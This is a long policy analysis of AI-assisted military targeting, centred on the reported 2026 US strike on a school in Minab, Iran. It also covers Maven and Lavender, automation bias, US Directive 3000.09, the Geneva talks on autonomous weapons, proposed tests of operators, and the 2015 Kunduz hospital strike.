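On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The US government has not publicly accepted this. The full report has been nearly complete for months, but according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials intended to withhold it until after the elections. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry.

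Their accounts agree that the error began with an old record. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as military. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's investigation, says that commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures in 2018. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separation to 2015. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the targeting database.

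Targeting staff reportedly relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the images from 2018. Either the staff's imagery was older than reported, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it as one. Newer imagery would have solved the first problem, but solving the second would have required staff to examine the imagery they had more carefully.

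Several people could have caught the mistake:

- Analysts looked at the building again after 2019, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, but nobody updated the main database.
- Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two sources put this down to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.
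- No specialist in reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. Such a review was optional, and US Central Command had cut its team for this work from ten people to one.
- People usually recheck a planned target 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If anyone did so at Minab, the check failed.

### Did software play a part?

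Semafor's sources said in March that people, not AI, were to blame, and that AI might have caught the error. Bloomberg's sources gave a more mixed account in September, saying that Maven processed the site under its old label and recommended it as a target for the first day. They said some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

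Both accounts can be right about the part they describe. The wrong label was years old and would have been just as wrong on a paper list, but Maven may have changed how many people checked it and for how long. Maven did not flag the school as a problem, but apparently nobody had set it up to flag contradictions. The staff who expected it to do so made an error like that of the Gettysburg's crew, who read meaning into a missing signal from equipment that was not working.

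CNN's reporting casts some doubt on the idea that people deferred to machines. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the platform where staff develop targets had built-in prompts to re-verify old intelligence. In that case, commanders overrode sound computer-generated advice, which looks more like haste than automation bias. Distrust of software would not have prevented it. The warnings may have become routine because so many records were out of date, but no published account gives a number.

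On this evidence, software probably did not cause the original error, but it may well have helped keep it from being corrected, through speed and misplaced reliance. I am more confident about the effect of speed, because the officials who described the compressed schedule also attributed it to an order for an overwhelming opening attack.

### The options that reach a commander

Automation bias affects how people respond to a recommendation. Software can also affect an attack earlier, by determining which options a commander sees.

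Suppose that ten sites support the same enemy missile unit, and the software shows the commander only the three with the highest military value. The fourth is worth almost as much and has no houses near it. Under Article 57(3), the fourth site is the better choice because attacking it would endanger fewer civilians. The commander cannot choose it because it is not on her screen, and she may never learn that she should have, however carefully she weighs the other three.

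The same applies to the choice of means. Maven's courses of action specify a unit, a munition and a direction of attack. If the software ranks them by how soon each unit can fire, it may omit options such as waiting until evening, which could save everyone in a building that is occupied only by day.

Staff officers have always filtered options for their commanders, often badly, but a commander can ask a staff officer what he left out and why. Software accounts for civilian risk only if someone has included it in the ranking criteria, and the commander has to know whether they did. One fairly easy remedy is to show the software's top-ranked option beside the best option under a different ranking, such as the one with the lowest expected civilian harm.

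### More targets and less restraint

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli scholars of international law, argue that producing targets faster pushes armed forces closer to the limit of what the law allows. This effect would remain even if every recommendation were accurate and officers checked each one.

In the past, armies often stayed well below that limit, partly because finding targets was slow. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said in 2023 that the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a new system produced 100 a day. An army with only 50 targets a year will concentrate on the important ones, but with 100 a day it can also attack storehouses and junior fighters.

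Suppose each strike is expected to kill three civilians, and each target is important enough to make that lawful. Ten strikes would kill 30 civilians and a hundred would kill 300. The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, so an army could comply with it in every strike while civilian deaths rose tenfold.

The margin for error also shrinks as the targets get less important. Three expected civilian deaths may be far from excessive if the target is a brigade commander, but already at the limit if the target is one of his guards. An officer who underestimates the number of civilians in the building by two would then approve an attack on the guard she should have refused.

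Reports from Gaza fit this pattern. Abraham's sources said the army bombed homes only to kill senior commanders before the war, but that in the war's first weeks officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior operative. The New York Times later reported an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The IDF says it assesses the proportionality of each strike individually and denies having a policy of killing people in their homes.

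Israel's leaders loosened the rules after Hamas killed about 1,200 people, and they might have done so even if the army had used an intelligence system other than Lavender. But permission to bomb the homes of junior fighters has little effect unless someone can supply thousands of names and addresses. An army with more targets than it needs can also be ordered to strike only those far from civilians.

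### Precautions throughout the targeting cycle

Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo examine AI decision support across the whole targeting cycle, while much of the argument about these systems concerns the officer who approves a target. In this cycle, armed forces set objectives, develop targets, match them with weapons, approve and carry out the strikes, and assess the results. Software now contributes at most of these stages, and the duty to take precautions applies at more than one of them.

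Minab shows why this matters, because a mistake at one stage spoiled the precautions at the next:

| Stage | Main precaution | What reportedly happened at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the target | Verify that it is military | The database kept an old label, and commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence |
| Choosing weapon and time | Limit harm to civilians | No civilian-harm specialist looked for a safer option |
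| Approving the strike | Assess proportionality | Staff were highly confident that the site was military |
| Carrying it out | Cancel if the error becomes apparent | No account suggests that anyone realised in time |
| Assessing the result | Learn, so as to protect civilians in later strikes | By early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review |

A proportionality assessment depends on an accurate description of the target. If a school is misidentified as a naval facility, someone estimating the civilian deaths from a strike will not count the pupils, and a lawyer reviewing that estimate could find nothing wrong with the reasoning. Adding a more careful person at the point of approval would therefore have helped only if she had rechecked what the building was.

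The last stage, the review after a strike, affects the next strike. CNN's sources said that Central Command restricted access to interviews with those involved, and that these interviews could have helped officers who were still choosing targets in Iran. A US official disputed that the review was missing, saying the independent investigation had replaced it. Either way, officers kept using similar data and tools for months without a public or widely shared account of what had failed.

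### Does software free time for judgement?

Defenders of these systems argue that software does the tedious work of collecting and comparing data, which leaves people more time for the legal questions. The arithmetic allows for this. Imagine a staff of 20 with ten hours to prepare a day's strikes, or 200 working hours. Without software, each target takes three hours of preparation and one hour of checking, so they can handle 50. Software then cuts the preparation to six minutes:

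| Targets prepared | Time to check each one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3 hours 54 minutes |
| 182 | About 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes |

The software can nearly quadruple the time for checking if a commander keeps the old number of targets, which is the benefit its defenders describe, but it can cut that time by nine-tenths if the commander asks for 1,000 targets. The reports from Gaza and Iran both describe commanders who wanted more targets.

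The other half of the defence is that software may identify targets better than people do, and it does sometimes find what they miss. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in the Syrian village of Barisha that targeted the leader of Islamic State. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, it reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account.

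If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The law required someone to establish who was inside, which Maven could not do. When detection improves but identification does not, a commander has more things to attack but no more reason to think they are lawful targets.

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, so the larger number of strikes explains only part of the increase in deaths.

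The figures do not show that Maven caused the deaths. The United States had also loosened its targeting rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and relied more on contractors. Which strikes involved Maven is also secret. Still, the figures count against any confident claim that the software made strikes safer. A fair test would compare strikes on similar targets with and without Maven, and only the armed forces have the data to do this.

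Software could still be useful for the narrower job of checking targets. After Minab, Palantir reportedly enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag anything that might disqualify it, and this feature has already found some anomalies. This seems a better use of the technology than producing longer lists of targets, since software can check dates repeatedly without fatigue. But the feature is limited by its data, and it would not have found the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had connected the system that held it. Staff may also treat a target with no flags as verified, which is roughly what some are said to have done before the feature existed.

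### What verification required in each war

Israel and the United States both had a duty under customary law to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

In Gaza, reviewers had to establish whether a particular man belonged to the fighting force, whether he was in the building, and who else was there. An average accuracy of 90 per cent does not show that any one man belonged to it, because the average covers both people about whom the army was nearly certain and people who only just passed the threshold. The law presumes each person to be a civilian in case of doubt. Reviewers could have used Lavender's scores to identify the cases that needed the most work.

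The IDF could answer that it was fighting tens of thousands of militants hidden among civilians, and that a man it did not attack today might kill its soldiers tomorrow. That argument is serious when the man is moving towards a firing position, but much weaker when he is a junior member asleep at home, where the army has been able to find him night after night. The duty also covers effort as well as results, so an army with an error rate it finds acceptable has still not met the duty if a few more minutes with the file would have lowered that rate. If the officers' accounts are accurate, 20 seconds and a check of the target's sex fell well short. The person who approved the strike had the authority to refuse it and access to the intelligence, but no time to use that intelligence.

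The case for checking targets is clearer in Iran, because the building did not move and the United States chose when to start the war. Fifty analysts could have spent an hour on each of the first 1,000 targets in 20 hours, and they could have seen the football field in a recent commercial satellite image. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, "especially when the operations are launched by choice".

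A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats relying on outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Lawfare points out that an honest mistake does not excuse forces that failed to take measures that would have prevented it, such as keeping lists of protected sites up to date.

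If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed warnings may be the most damaging fact for the United States. An officer looking at an outdated record that shows no sign of uncertainty may have no doubt to resolve. Once she is warned that the record has expired, she has reason to doubt it, and the Pentagon's own manual starts from a presumption that the building is protected. A military could block any strike that relies on an expired record until someone has looked at a recent picture and signed for it.

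## What current rules say about operators: the US directive and the Geneva text

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It probably did not apply to the staff who listed the Minab school as a target, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out software like Maven that only proposes targets. For people who operate the weapons themselves, however, its rules are among the most detailed that any government has published.

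The other important text comes from Geneva, where the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The treaty restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In September 2026 the parties' expert group agreed on non-binding elements of a possible instrument. The US directive binds the US armed forces as policy, but the Pentagon can rewrite it, and President Trump has ordered it to do so.

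### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). One of the people who revised it in January 2023 explains in War on the Rocks that department rules required a review after ten years. The war in Ukraine had also shown how useful AI-enabled weapons are when jamming disrupts remotely piloted ones.

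The US directive's central rule requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule is about design, a weapon satisfies it if a careful officer could exercise judgement with it, even if the officers who use it rarely do. Another clause, on conduct, requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

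The directive does not define "appropriate" in either place. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version. In 2018 the United States told the Geneva experts that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It covers autonomous weapons too, and sets out how to get them approved. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but that may only describe current practice.

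### Interfaces, training and tests

The rules on interfaces would have helped in some of the earlier cases. An interface must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Near Karbala in 2003, the tactical director did not realise that his order to bring launchers to "ready" would make the system fire. Interfaces must also give transparent feedback on the system's status, which the Gettysburg's crew needed when their IFF equipment failed.

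However, an interface could meet these requirements and still display a missile symbol without indicating that the classification might be wrong. The clauses on interfaces mention neither evidence against a classification nor the software's uncertainty. The directive does call for technologies and data sources that are transparent to "relevant personnel", but those could be engineers or auditors instead of the operator.

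The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgement and use the weapon lawfully. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. These requirements are close to what Hawley wanted for Patriot crews. But the directive sets no minimum hours or pass mark, and a service that is short of operators has a reason to be lenient when it certifies its own.

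A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. This is a real safeguard with a searching drone, because the drone must stop searching when its time runs out. But the commander chooses the limits, and could let a drone search over a town for three hours and still satisfy the clause.

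The directive's testing rules require realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, and retesting when changes to the weapon or its surroundings require it. The definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, which gives testers a basis for examining the crew as well as the hardware. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no number and does not mention automation bias.

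### Which weapons senior officials review

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three, including two from the first group, must approve them again before fielding. The second group must verify that training, interfaces and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. This is the directive's strongest clause on operators because it requires evidence about people, not only a plan.

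Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. Patriot in automatic mode fits this description when it defends a base. A similar new weapon could therefore reach the field without senior officials checking whether its crews can supervise it, even though the 2003 shootdowns are among the best evidence that crews may not be able to. The general rules on training, testing and interfaces would still apply.

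The exemption has a sensible purpose, since armed forces have used such defences for decades and a long review could leave a base unprotected. But it is based on the weapon's purpose, not on the time and information available, which determine how hard the weapon is to supervise. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review for other weapons in urgent cases.

The Pentagon has been shortening reviews elsewhere. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the required information. That may be enough time to read a file, but it is unlikely to be enough to find out how crews perform. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo also states that delivering a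 weapon does not count as success unless operators have the training to use it lawfully and safely.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The survey does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because the GAO compared the projects with a 2021 memo instead, and some projects were at an early stage.

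### Doctrine for the officer with a target list

The joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 is more relevant to officers who approve targets that software proposes. The Pentagon has not published the doctrine, but Bloomberg News obtained it. It warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the effects and timing of attacks in their area and for following the law of war.

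These warnings are right, but they give an officer little to act on because they don't explain how to tell when she is relying on the software too much. The doctrine states a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. It also predicts that AI will speed up operations and that the pace of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

Widening the directive would be one way to close the gap between the two documents. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Rules on testing and operator training might then apply to software such as Maven. But a definition this broad could also cover maps and databases, and reviewers would have to decide which changes to them matter.

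### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and calls for a curriculum to train the people who use them.

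The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". This ability is easier to test than "appropriate" judgment, because a tester can see whether someone corrected the system. But the definition does not specify who must have it, or whether the correction has to come before the weapon hits anything.

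The deadline fell on 3 September. By early December no revised directive appeared to be public, so the 2023 text remains the latest available to outsiders. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it. It approved the targeting doctrine in April, but the public did not learn of it until June, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions, most of them about safeguards and staffing. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from decision-support software's recommendations. He also asked what protects civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff assigned to reducing civilian harm. The following week, Gallego told NOTUS that he had received no reply.

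### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would put much of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgement. This is more demanding than designing a weapon to allow that judgement. Systems would also need to permit supervision, give operators adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene or take manual control.

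Two of the draft's requirements would help later efforts to measure how operators perform. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could hold reports of incidents like the false Patriot tracks that the Jordan battery encountered, provided that commanders do not punish crews for filing them.

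The committee left "appropriate" undefined too. The full Senate still had to pass the bill, and the House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was not very worried about an update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law that a human decides on the use of force.

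### The Geneva draft of December 2025

In Geneva, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked for two and a half years on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising as delegations commented. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is more specific about operators than the US directive in several places. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

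The Geneva text's main requirement was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should ensure this partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A human should assess the legal obligations, and the weapon should not significantly change its own mission parameters. States should also make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism.

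The draft named automation bias and called on states to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible". It also recommended understandable interfaces, realistic tests, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. Most of these clauses used "should", which in diplomatic texts signals a recommendation. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports complaints that testing and training were only recommended.

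In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the measures on interfaces and training but insisted that accountability depends on meaningful human control. In another comment on the text, it called automation bias a threat to such control. The coalition prefers to address algorithmic bias by banning weapons that target people, because it believes nobody can eliminate that bias.

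### What survived in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UNODA (2026) page for the meeting, run by the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The chair's explanations and the delegates' statements show several changes from the December draft:

| December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
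| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | The final text specifies how people exercise control, with "relevant measures"; the chair's summary does not list the limits |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | A clause on mission parameters was still in the text on the last day |
| Capabilities and limits "are understood" | Use and expected effects "can be understood" |
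| Mitigate data bias and automation bias | The draft of 3 September still had safeguards on bias |
| Understandable interfaces and training, to support accountability | The final text has measures on accountability; the chair's summary does not list them |
| Refrain from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Removed on 3 September |

The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" matters most for operators. Under the new wording, it might be enough for a state to provide a clear manual, even if nobody has read it. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, In den Bosch explained that a state can hardly ensure that someone understands a weapon, only that they can. This is a fair point, because no training works on everyone, but a state can test whether its operators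 understand a weapon and keep those who don't from using it.

In the same transcript, Switzerland called the compromise draft a "possible landing zone" and a minimum, and warned against diluting it further. Austria and Brazil regretted losing the paragraph on manufacturing and acquisition but did not block the text. Armenia was pleased that the text still included legal reviews and the safeguards on reliability and bias.

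According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record on the last day that whether a system meets the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The US directive, by contrast, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself would therefore count as an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text, even if its users always approve each strike. The chair added that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have selected themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the weapon chooses.

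Türkiye then stated that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control. Other states may read the phrase more strictly. The agreement therefore does not settle whether an operator has enough control when deciding in a few seconds from a symbol on a screen.

In den Bosch presented the result to diplomats the following week, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained there that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and said that states should choose their own forms and methods of control.

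### Two more years of talks

By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate based on the Geneva text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The ICRC (2026) urged states not to narrow the definition, because all the other provisions depend on it. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

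The parties' review conference in Geneva ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, but the conference did not agree to do so. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

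The group now has to produce an instrument rather than just keep talking. But decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single state can still prevent the result from becoming a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. According to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for resisting stronger language.

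### Measuring automation bias

When a state reports that it has mitigated automation bias, a reviewer could ask for the results of an exercise that includes deliberately wrong recommendations and counts how many the officers catch. This is a better test than checking the training slides and the warning in the manual, because people can sit through a lecture on automation bias and still follow wrong advice. Airport security already does something similar. Software occasionally projects the image of a weapon onto a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices.

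Officers also make mistakes without software, so the reviewer should give similar cases to officers who receive no recommendation. If those officers wrongly approve 10 targets in 100, and officers who see wrong recommendations wrongly approve 30 in 100, the advice accounts for 20 of the 30 errors. The reviewer should also count how often officers reject correct recommendations, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

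Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as the software failing to mark a clinic beside the target. An officer who checks only what the software displays would tend to catch wrong recommendations but miss omissions.

A good result proves more when the test contains more planted errors. If officers miss a share *p* of errors, the chance that they catch all *n* in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5 per cent, that chance first drops below 5 per cent at n = 59. Officers who catch all 59 have therefore shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of errors.

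People also get careless when errors are rare, so a realistic test has to hide the planted errors among many correct recommendations. The last two columns assume one error in every 50 files and five minutes for each file:

| Miss rate to rule out | Planted errors, all caught | Files to review | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 | 121 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 | 246 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 | 1,246 |

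Twenty officers could complete the middle row in about 12 hours each, which is a reasonable amount of time for a system that may propose thousands of targets. The result would describe the group but not each officer. Each would see only about three planted errors, so an officer who misses half of all errors would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

Commanders could run the same test during a war, but only if something reliably prevents strikes on the planted targets. Officers may also learn to recognise the planted targets, for instance because their files are unusually tidy. Investigators could guard against this by reusing real cases in which the military later discovered a mistake.

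### Measuring judgement and control

Other clauses can be tested in a similar way:

| Rule | What a file can show | What an exercise can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on system status (US) | The screen has a status light | How long a crew takes to notice that a sensor has failed |
| Operators understand the weapon's limits (US) | Training certificates | How often they predict correctly what it will do in an unfamiliar setting |
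| Timely deactivation (Geneva draft) | An abort command exists | The share of attacks that operators stop after civilians appear |
| Appropriate judgement (US) | A named person approves attacks | The share of decisions that an unhurried panel would reverse |

The average time crews take to abort an attack can be within the limit even when some crews are too slow. Suppose an operator has 15 seconds to abort after civilians appear, and crews take 12 seconds on average. If one crew in four takes longer than 15 seconds, a quarter of the attacks still go ahead. The measurement should include the time the command takes to reach the weapon, which the OFFSET commanders found could be the longest part.

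"Appropriate" judgement is the hardest to measure because it is partly a question of values. A panel of experienced officers and lawyers could review a random sample of approvals without knowing what the officer chose. The panel would have plenty of time and all the intelligence the officer had when she decided. If it would reverse 2 per cent of the approvals, haste probably did little damage, but a figure of 20 per cent would mean that the officers needed more time or better information. Experts also disagree, so a second panel should review some of the same cases to show how much disagreement to expect.

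Even with these tests, a government would have to decide what miss rate is tolerable, based on the consequences of a mistake. A battery crew facing chemical warheads may reasonably accept more risk than an officer choosing among buildings that could still be attacked the next day. A government that had to write down its threshold would be accepting the risk knowingly, which nobody seems to have done for Patriot in 2003.

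The tests also have to be realistic. In another United Nations transcript, a delegate to the Geneva talks argued that trials must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. An exercise with rested crews and good radio links would overstate how well a weapon will perform when tired crews use it under jamming.

### Flexible wording or binding limits

The main argument for the flexible word "appropriate" is that it lets the required human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make sense for a drone over a city, but it could keep a ship under missile attack from stopping the missiles in time. A rule loose enough for the ship would give people in the city too little protection.

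Technology also changes faster than treaties. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be out of date within six months, and Horowitz said that he and his colleagues had drafted the 2023 directive to be adaptable. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, the United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient. Loose wording also makes agreement possible, since Russia and China both accepted the September report.

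But flexible wording leaves each armed force to judge its own compliance. NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and Britain for "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states in Geneva advocated "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. An army could adopt any of these phrases without changing what its operators do. A policy is also easier to withdraw than a binding treaty. Trump's order gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite rules that had taken a decade to develop.

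Binding limits on time, area and targets have the advantage of being easier to check than whether an officer's judgement was appropriate, because whether a weapon searched for longer than an hour, for example, is a matter of fact. Outsiders would often lack access to the weapon's software, but Ukrainian investigators did manage to read the target list from the wreckage of a Russian drone.

A fixed number may not suit every setting. An hour may be far too long beside a market and needlessly short over open sea. The countries that build most of these weapons might also refuse to join a treaty that sets such numbers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and five European neighbours of Russia left it over the winter of 2025–26.

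A workable compromise would require states to follow a set procedure but let them choose the numerical limits. For each mission, a commander would have to record limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks before activating the weapon. For each type of weapon, a state would have to test real crews with planted errors and late changes, and bar the weapon from any setting in which the crews failed. States could keep the results secret but publish the method, so that others could judge whether the test was serious. Limits could then differ between a ship's defences and a drone that searches for targets, but a state could not call its control appropriate without having examined it.

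Such a rule would need people to carry it out. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The division that teaches the department's staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

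## When human error becomes a commander's legal responsibility

Tests and training reduce errors, but some attacks will still hit the wrong people. An attack may break IHL, and the state may have to answer for it, even if no individual committed a crime. No court appears to have tried anyone for following wrong advice from targeting software, so the closest guide is the US military's investigation of its 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. No autonomous weapon took part and no software proposed the target, but the investigators applied the law in detail to tired, hurried people who had misidentified a building.

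### Sixty-eight minutes over a hospital

The Taliban captured Kunduz in late September 2015, and US special forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in. On the night of 2 October, Afghan forces set out to clear a government compound they believed the Taliban held. An American AC-130 gunship, which circles a target and fires cannon from its side, was supporting them, but it fired on a trauma hospital about 400 metres from the compound. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, ran the hospital.

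U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) traces how an aircrew mistook a hospital for its target. The crew took off 69 minutes early without the usual briefing, and an emailed list of protected sites never reached the aircraft. After avoiding a threat from the ground, they flew a course that made their sensors less accurate. When they entered the target compound's coordinates, they saw an empty field. They searched nearby and found a large compound 300 metres to the south, which was the hospital.

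The American ground commander could see neither compound and relied on what Afghan officers told him. His air controller took 15 seconds to confirm that the crew had found the target. When the crew reported nine men there, the controller replied that the Taliban held the compound and that the men were therefore hostile.

The crew then moved directly overhead, where their sensors worked better, and entered the coordinates again. This time they saw the right compound. They asked for a description, and the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. That roughly fitted the hospital, so they went back to it, trusting a vague radio description over their sensors. They had some reason to doubt the sensors, since the same coordinates had just led them to a field, but they failed to allow for the sensors being more accurate from overhead.

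The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF began telephoning officials at 2:19. An American officer asked the crew whether they had hit the trauma centre "to the south". They answered that all their fire had landed in and around the T-shaped building, which was the trauma centre. The gunship stopped firing at 2:38, after 211 rounds. The duty to cancel an attack begins when the error becomes apparent, and the people who could stop this one took 19 minutes from MSF's first call to realise that the building under fire was the hospital.

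The investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) puts the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

### Findings and discipline

The investigators concluded that the ground commander and the aircraft commander had broken the law of armed conflict. Neither knew that the building was a hospital, but both had a "duty to know" and the means to find out. The hospital had been in the US military's no-strike database for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its coordinates by email. Treating wounded Taliban fighters did not make the hospital a lawful target.

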